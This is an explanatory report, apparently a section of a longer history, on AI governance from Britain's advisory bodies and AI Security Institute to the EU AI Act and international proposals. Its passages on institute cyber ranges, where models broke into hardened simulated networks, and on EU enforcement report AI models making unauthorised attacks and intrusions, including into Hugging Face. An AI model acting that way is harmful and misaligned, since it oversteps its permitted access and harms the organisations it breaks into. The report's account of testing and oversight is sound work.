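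The replacement also gives people something close to a right to an explanation. A company must explain an unfavourable decision and tell the person affected how to find out what data the system used, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement of Its Landmark AI*. The person can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. These rights will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

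## 2016–2023: From advisory bodies to AI safety institutes

An impact assessment deals with one system at a time, but several groups in Britain also wanted a permanent body of experts to consider AI as a whole and advise the government. The government created one in 2018 and had broken it up by 2025. By then it had put far more money into an institute that runs its own tests on AI models.

### Advisers in Britain and America

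In October 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would study the social, ethical and legal effects of AI, draw up principles and advise the government on any limits the technology needed. The committee wanted the commission to include lawyers, philosophers and members of the public as well as engineers.

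The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. Companies, engineers and the European Parliament were all working on AI ethics, but it was unclear whether they were learning from each other. The committee quoted Geoff Mulgan, head of the innovation charity Nesta, who had written that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

Some of those who gave evidence suggested stronger bodies. Nesta wanted a commission with powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which the government had since disbanded. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK expected AI to need something like the Civil Aviation Authority. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge preferred an inquiry like Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into fertility treatment, which led to a licensing authority for clinics. The committee recommended a commission that would only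 advise. According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the government replied in January 2017. It never set up the commission.

That June the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for the sciences and the humanities, called for an independent body to oversee how the country governs data. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) argued that existing arrangements could not keep pace with the technology. The law firm Bristows' *Data Management and Use* (2017) lists three things the academies thought good governance must do: anticipate and monitor risks, set standards, and enforce rules and put things right. The proposed body would oversee the whole system and investigate novel questions.

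In November 2017 the government announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Royal Society's *Data management*, a note on a seminar about the academies' proposal, welcomed the chance to inform the new centre's work. The Conservative manifesto had promised a Data Use and Ethics Commission a month before the academies reported, so their proposal was not the only source of the idea.

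The Centre could publish reviews but could not make anyone act on them. In 2020, for example, it recommended that public bodies disclose how they use algorithms in important decisions about people. The government responded in 2021 with a standard disclosure form, which was voluntary at first.

Ministers had promised to give the Centre a basis in law but never did, so they could close it without asking Parliament. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, they disbanded its advisory board in September 2023 without a public announcement and planned to consult a pool of outside experts instead. In February 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, DSIT, the science department that ran it, said the new name reflected its mission more accurately. In January 2025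 the department split the unit's staff among other teams, as the unit explained in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

The United States took longer to set up an advisory committee. Cantwell and Delaney's 2017 bill to create one failed, but Congress created a similar committee in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2021. The Commerce Department appointed the committee's first 27 members in April 2022. They could advise the president on topics ranging from research to the effect of AI on jobs, but their advice was not binding. The act does not mention the earlier bill, so the case for a link depends on the similarity between the two committees.

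### Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Ministers who wanted to know whether such models could help someone make a weapon had to rely largely on what the companies told them. An advisory board could not help much, because its members had no better access to the models than anyone else.

The British government set up a taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, more than ten times the Centre's original funding, and recruited AI researchers to run it. On 1 and 2 November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the Commerce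 Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary. The British government described its institute from the start as a research body, not a regulator.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that some critics thought Sunak was concentrating on headline-grabbing threats to humanity's existence and leaving out other concerns. Weeks earlier, he had disbanded the Centre's advisory board, which had dealt with the AI that Britain was already using, such as programs that predict welfare fraud.

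### How an institute tests a model

An AI company usually gives an institute remote access to an early version of its model for testing, and may turn off the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. Testers can then measure what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. The results apply only to the version tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (its name since 2025) received a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after its first round of tests and reported that this version was better at hacking.

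The testers then choose which abilities to look for, concentrating on those that could cause the most serious harm, such as helping someone develop a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. By late 2025 the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

The simplest tests are short tasks. For hacking, the institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the length of task that a model can usually complete. This gives only a rough trend over time, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard. A more realistic test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into by combining many steps on its own.

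Finally, the institute reports what it found. The company can use the results to fix weaknesses before release. The institute often publishes a summary, but it cannot order the company to delay or withdraw the model.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to break into an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network. The institute wanted Zero Energy to be better defended, with no deliberate way in.

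The range imitated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and that the government's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security. The range had three separate groups of Windows accounts and computers, one each for general business, network management and research. Each model started on a machine outside these groups, with no password for any of them. The testers told it only to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

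| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve of its runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the real rate is probably above 78%. Both successful models also ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

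The network was easier to attack than the institute had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their traffic look internal, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. No security team was watching. But the network also gave the models fewer ways in than most companies would, because it had no cloud services and no real users who might click on a malicious link. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test attacks from outside and inside the network.

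The institute had spent five months on the range and expected it to remain useful for much longer. Now that a model succeeds every time, the institute can use the range to measure further improvement only by whether runs get faster or cheaper. A testing body therefore has to keep building harder tests as quickly as companies improve their models.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its own safety report on 17 November, which gave the model the company's highest risk rating for cybersecurity. It launched the model with tighter safeguards. The institute thought its results supported that rating, but the public did not see them until two weeks later.

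### New names and new masters

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that its work "won't change", as DIGIT reported. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed the institute's priorities as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to a statement on the UK Parliament website, the institute did not focus on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and other parts of Kyle's department handled those issues.

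The name change brought the institute closer to the security services. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute criticised the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now thought the government was turning towards military uses of AI models that were vulnerable to cyberattack.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The centre's tasks now included assessing foreign models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that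 in November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Britain's institute also moved closer to the head of government, but openly. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the reorganisation a mistake, partly because it split the AI minister's responsibilities between two departments.

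Canada, which opened an institute in November 2024, offers a useful comparison:

| | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | "Tiny", according to ABC News | A small office that relies on outside researchers |
| Budget | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| Legal basis | No statute; part of the Cabinet Office | No statute as of June 2026; part of the Commerce Department | No statute; created within the industry department |
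| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary agreements, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 | No power to demand it; joint tests with other institutes |

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make it harder for the executive to close the centre, as happened to the British one, but would not by itself oblige companies to hand over their models.

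All three belong to an international network of ten members that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In one, they tested how well AI agents handled fraud, sensitive data and hacking tasks, partly to find out whether agents that behave safely in English also do so in other languages.

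### The resemblance to Calo's commission

Like the robotics commission that Ryan Calo proposed in 2014, the institutes give the government technical experts who can advise but not punish. Some of their supporters also hope, as Calo did, that they will grow into regulators.

But Calo's experts would mostly have explained technology to other agencies, legislators and judges. The institutes run their own experiments on companies' unreleased products, which he did not propose. They also focus more narrowly on general-purpose models and a short list of severe risks, so they would be of little help to a judge hearing a case about a faulty robot.

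No known founding document of either institute cites Calo. The British government compared its 2023 taskforce with the one that had bought Covid vaccines. A closer forerunner is *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), in which Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments to measure what AI systems can do. The institutes therefore support Calo's argument that governments needed technical staff more than they show that his proposal persuaded anyone. They did not develop from the British advisory bodies either. The commission proposed by the Commons committee was never created, and the Centre's functions went to other teams.

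### Access by permission

The institutes can test only what companies agree to show them. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test their models before release. Access has improved since then, but a company can still choose which version to provide and how long the testers have with it. Kyle promised in November 2024 to make the companies' commitments legally binding.

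That had not happened by September 2026, when MPs raised the issue again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether companies had to report such incidents. In the United States, the voluntary federal review that the White House announced in June 2026 asks companies for up to 30 days' early access to certain models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

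The British institute's main answer is that cooperation gets results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body and credits it with helping companies fix weaknesses before their systems were widely used. Companies have a reason to take part because they get expert testing from people with links to the intelligence services.

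The institute also publishes findings that companies may not like. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. It has also published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its own cyber tests. Despite the critical report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before release two months later. But a company that expected a result bad enough to stop a launch could avoid the test by not sending the model.

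## 2017–2024: From the European Parliament's robot resolution to the AI Act

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to AI companies' models, which the British and American institutes can only request. The AI Act of 2024 gave the Commission this power, after seven years of argument that began with the European Parliament's resolution on robots.

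### The 2017 resolution

Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce EU laws, but they can ask the Commission to propose one, and it must give reasons if it refuses. They made such a request on 16 February 2017 in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Sources differ on the vote count, but both show a large majority. EU Reporter (2017) gave it as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

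The main requests were:

- an EU agency for robotics and AI, which would advise public authorities, monitor how people used robots and recommend rules
- an EU register of advanced robots
- compulsory insurance, and a fund to pay victims when no policy covered the damage
- a "black box" in advanced robots that recorded what the machine did and the logic behind it
- a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, with "licences" for designers and users

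The Parliament asked the Commission only to consider creating an agency, and did not choose a liability rule. It wanted the Commission to compare strict liability with what it called a risk management approach, which would hold the person best able to reduce the risk liable, whether or not they had been careless.

The licences for designers and users were lists of duties, not permits that someone would issue or revoke. Designers, for example, were supposed to build in kill switches and get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. Users were not to turn a robot into a weapon.

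Most of the resolution was about machines that could physically hurt someone. Its definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which fits a delivery robot much better than a program that ranks job applicants. Members also rejected a tax on robot owners that would have supported workers who lost their jobs, according to Insurance Journal (2017), and the robotics industry welcomed that decision.

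### Electronic persons

The Parliament asked the Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots could, in the long run, become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. This option got far more attention than the others in the resolution.

The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued separately from their shareholders. Suppose a delivery robot that has learned from experience knocks over a pedestrian, and nobody can trace its behaviour to a mistake by the maker, the owner or whoever trained it. The Parliament feared that the pedestrian would have no one to sue. If the robot were an electronic person, she could claim against the robot itself, and an insurance policy or a fund would pay. Under a related option, she could use the robot's registration number to look up the fund, its contributors and its limits.

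The European Parliament's 2017 resolution suggested that manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund might get limited liability. If the fund held €100,000 and an injured person's costs were €500,000, that person could lose most of their compensation even if the manufacturer could afford to pay it.

In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, organised an open letter against legal personality for robots. In her appeal for signatures, which SIDO Lyon (2018) published, she explained that the Commission might include the idea in the AI strategy it was drafting. Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed, and the number later passed 200. The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", and thought that science fiction and sensational press reports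 had distorted the Parliament's view of robots.

The signatories argued on legal grounds that a company always has people who represent and direct it, whereas an electronic person might have nobody. A legislator could have dealt with that by requiring each robot to have a human representative. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* describes a more practical objection, that the status would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. A manufacturer can redesign an unsafe robot, but has less reason to do so if someone else's fund pays for the accidents.

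The letter made the proposal sound more definite than it was. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) reports that Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who led the Parliament's work on robots, told the chamber that robots were not human beings and that nobody was trying to treat them as such. The resolution placed responsibility on humans "at least at the present stage". Still, the Commission left electronic personhood out of its strategy in April 2018, and in October 2020 the Parliament agreed that AI systems did not need legal personality.

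### From ethics guidelines to product law

The Commission had answered the Parliament on 16 May 2017. According to the National Law Review, it announced work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. A similar approach had appeared in the debate before the vote, where, according to Kalogeraki's report, one reply was that EU rules on machinery, product safety and medical devices already applied to robots.

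In March 2018 the European Commission (2018) invited applications for an expert group to draft ethics guidelines. It chose 52 people from companies, universities and campaign groups. Their voluntary guidelines, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical safety, transparency and accountability.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained publicly that it had watered down the "red lines" he had helped draft, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He called the result ethics washing. Two months later the group recommended that governments ban the mass scoring of citizens, and the AI Act eventually did.

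Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, had promised to start on AI legislation within her first hundred days. In February 2020, the Commission published a white paper proposing binding requirements for high-risk AI, including recruitment software, with checks before sale. Much of the content came from the experts' seven requirements, so this is one case where documents link voluntary principles to a later law. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its explanation referred mainly to the Parliament's resolutions of October 2020, so the link to the 2017 resolution was indirect.

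The decisive choice was to treat AI as a product. Since the 1980s, EU legislators have generally set broad safety requirements for goods such as toys and lifts and left the technical details to private standards bodies. A manufacturer that follows an official European standard can presume it has met the law's requirements. The manufacturer checks the product, or pays an approved company to do so, and attaches the CE mark that allows its sale throughout the EU. National authorities then look for dangerous products already on sale.

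This approach meant the EU did not have to set up a licensing authority like the one Andrew Tutt wanted in the United States. It also suited the EU's legal powers, which are strong where different national rules would obstruct trade. In 2017 the Parliament had asked for a law based on the treaty article on the internal market, and the AI Act relies mainly on that article.

But an inspector can check whether a toy has a sharp edge more easily than whether a hiring program is fair. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two legal scholars, warned in 2021 that the proposed AI Act left important decisions about people's rights to private standards bodies, in which companies had far more influence than campaigners. The customer for a hiring program is also the employer, who may be satisfied with it even if it treats applicants unfairly.

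### A hiring program from design to sale

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal (Al-Maamari, 2025, *Between Innovation and Oversight*). It bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk and sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main requirement is that people are told they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no requirements for minimal-risk systems such as spam filters.

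In practice, it is often unclear which risk tier a system belongs in. In a study described by Al-Maamari, the appliedAI Institute classed 18% of more than 100 systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%.

A program that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the Act's high-risk list. Its path to the market will look like this once the duties apply:

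| Stage | What has to happen | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The maker decides whether the program is high-risk | The maker |
| Design | The maker identifies risks, examines the training data for bias, and builds in logs and a way for a person to overrule the program | The maker |
| Conformity assessment | The maker compares the program, its documents and the company's quality procedures with the Act's requirements | The maker |
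| Sale | The maker signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the program in an EU database | The maker; the public can read the entry |
| Use | The employer puts a competent person in charge, informs workers and applicants, and keeps the logs | The employer |
| After sale | The maker monitors the program and reports serious incidents | National authorities, which can demand documents or order a withdrawal |

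So no outsider has to examine the program before an employer uses it. Outside assessment is required for some other systems, such as medical devices that already need it, and for some biometric systems whose makers haven't fully followed official standards.

New York's law on hiring software requires an independent check for bias but does not require anyone to fix what it finds, whereas the EU's AI Act requires the maker to deal with bias but lets the maker check its own work. Neither law sets a minimum ratio between selection rates, so a European official who suspected discrimination would have to argue from the maker's documents and logs, though these are likely to contain more than a published ratio.

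A maker can avoid the high-risk duties if its program does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files by format, but it must record its reasons and still register the program. The exception does not cover programs that profile people, so almost no program that ranks job candidates qualifies. The EU has also banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, so nobody can lawfully sell a program there for reading applicants' emotions from video interviews.

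Other bans that began on the same date cover AI that exploits people's age or disability to manipulate them into harmful decisions, and databases of faces that companies collect indiscriminately from the internet.

### ChatGPT and the lobbying over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. A large language model can rank job applicants, write software or help with homework, so it has no single intended use. ChatGPT appeared while governments and the Parliament were still amending the proposal, and the main dispute became who should be responsible for such models.

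In September 2022 OpenAI gave EU officials a paper, obtained by Time magazine, in which it argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." OpenAI wanted the duties to depend on what a customer used the model for. In October 2022 the US government sent some European capitals an unofficial paper asking for a narrower definition of AI, according to the news site Euractiv. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Renault, Heineken and Siemens, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness.

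In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and publicly opposed strict rules.

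The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It still imposes binding duties on companies, but the heaviest apply only to the largest models. These papers are good evidence of what the lobbyists asked for but weaker evidence of why the negotiators compromised, because many legislators also worried about burdening small European companies.

Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exceptions for some open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

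The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

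The number appealed to legislators because it is easy to calculate before training starts. But it measures the size of the training run, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2025) called the threshold outdated and wanted the EU to raise it. Raising it would exempt some models that are more capable than the ones legislators had in mind in 2023. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model has none.

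Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it would have to show compliance another way.

The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 to supervise these models. The Parliament had wanted an independent EU body, but the office is part of the Commission, so the people who enforce the Act answer to politicians who also promote European industry.

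### Who pays for the damage

The EU's revised product liability law will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If the delivery robot from the earlier example injures a pedestrian, she can sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. She still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. But a court can make the manufacturer disclose evidence, and it can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer that still controls the robot's updates can be liable for faults that appear after the sale.

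This largely addresses the problem that the Parliament had hoped electronic personhood might solve. It does not help a job applicant who suffers discrimination, because the law covers only injury, damaged property and lost data.

A second law, the AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped the applicant. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused the program's decision. It would also have required the Commission to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance after five years. In February 2025, however, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, including the planned review, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who was leading the Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission of giving in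 to large technology companies.

The requests of 2017 had therefore reached these positions by December 2026:

| Request in 2017 | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| EU agency for robotics and AI | The AI Office, inside the Commission, which enforces rules as well as advising | Transformed |
| Register of advanced robots | A database of high-risk AI systems, mostly software; registration starts with the high-risk duties | Transformed, but not yet in use for most systems |
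| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | No general EU duty to insure AI, and no fund | Abandoned |
| A choice between strict liability and risk management | Revised product liability law, without a fault requirement; AI liability directive withdrawn | Transformed |
| Black box recorders | A duty to build logs into high-risk systems | Transformed, but not yet in force |
| Code of conduct for engineers | Voluntary guidelines in 2019, then binding duties on companies | Transformed |
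| Licences for designers and users | None | Abandoned |
| Study of electronic personhood | Left out by the Commission in 2018 and rejected by the Parliament in 2020 | Abandoned |

The link to the Parliament's resolution is clearest for product liability, because the Commission announced its work on liability in its reply to the Parliament. For the AI Office and the database, the evidence is mostly that they resemble what the resolution proposed. EU product law already had registers, and ChatGPT gave negotiators a more immediate reason to want a central office.

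### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring programs, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, as first proposed in November 2025, would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of technical standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and the national governments turned those limits into fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can't start earlier even if the standards are ready.

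Supporters of the delay see it as a fix for problems in putting the Act into practice. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. There is evidence for both. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their main contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. Without standards, the maker of a hiring program would have had to interpret the Act's general requirements itself, then check its own work against that interpretation.

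The Omnibus also strengthened parts of the Act. It gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI in the largest online platforms. The Commission had wanted to drop the requirement that makers register systems they considered exempt from the high-risk duties, but legislators kept it in a simpler form. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause.

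Critics regard the Omnibus as a retreat. Agustín Reyna, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews that the proposal amounted to deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". In July 2025, four months before the Commission proposed the delay, more than 40 European executives had asked for a two-year pause. Some of the changes have little to do with late standards. For example, companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to help develop that knowledge. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some AI in machines and vehicles out of the high-risk tier.

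The delay was reasonable for makers who had been waiting for standards, but the Commission could instead have written its own technical specifications, which the Act allows when the standards bodies are late. Job applicants will wait another 16 months for protection. Many may wait longer, because a program already on sale when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly.

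### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus added a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

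The ban clearly covers apps designed to undress people in photographs. General image generators are harder to judge. The maker of one breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the maker has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering requests and responding to reports of abuse. A single user who defeats good safeguards breaks the law but does not make the product illegal. The ban's provision on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

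This addition came much faster than the hiring rules. Legislators could describe the harm in a sentence, and few companies wanted to defend it.

### Enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's institute is much larger but has no such powers.

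OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

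In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office thought these were insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

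The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. But the Act's preamble states that developers of models with systemic risk should manage that risk throughout a model's life. If the exemption applies, the EU could regulate a model that customers use but not the same company's more dangerous prototype, even after the prototype has attacked someone in Europe.

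By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners, researchers and two members of the Parliament wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to verify what companies reported about their own models, because the strictest duties still depended on those reports. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or recall.

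## 2017–2025: Proposals for an international AI body

The European Commission can demand access only to models that reach the European market. In 2017 and 2018, academics and governments proposed bodies that would cover many more countries. Most of the designs resembled one of these institutions:

- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published research and report to governments
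- CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member countries fund jointly
- the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards and inspects countries' nuclear material

### The first designs

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, a 2017 article for the New York Times, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued for a shared international laboratory to teach machines to read. Machines had mastered chess and Go but still struggled in the real world. His model was CERN, where thousands of scientists had billions of dollars and shared their results with the world, while OpenAI had about 50 staff at the time. He wanted AI to become a public good and not belong to "a privileged few".

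Companies have since taught machines to read without such a project, but they own the results. Marcus's laboratory would have had no authority over private laboratories. It would have helped with oversight mainly by giving governments scientists with experience building advanced AI.

In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Rajesh Chidambaram wanted a single international regulator for every application of AI. A year later Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization where governments, companies and academics would discuss policy and set standards. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith explained that one country's rules on AI affect people elsewhere, and that its legislators have limited ability or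 desire to control those effects. Companies that work in several countries also face conflicting rules. But by then Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought an existing body might do the job as well as a new one.

The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an "international study group" on AI. The two governments issued the statement on 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit. That December, the Prime Minister of Canada announced a mandate for the group, which was named the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under this mandate, the panel would write reports at its members' request and "guide AI policy development", but it could not make rules.

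### American objections

By May 2019, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union had expressed interest in the panel, according to a meeting summary on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The United States was not on the list. At their Biarritz summit in August, G7 leaders agreed only to "explore ways" to share research on AI, as quoted in the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020).

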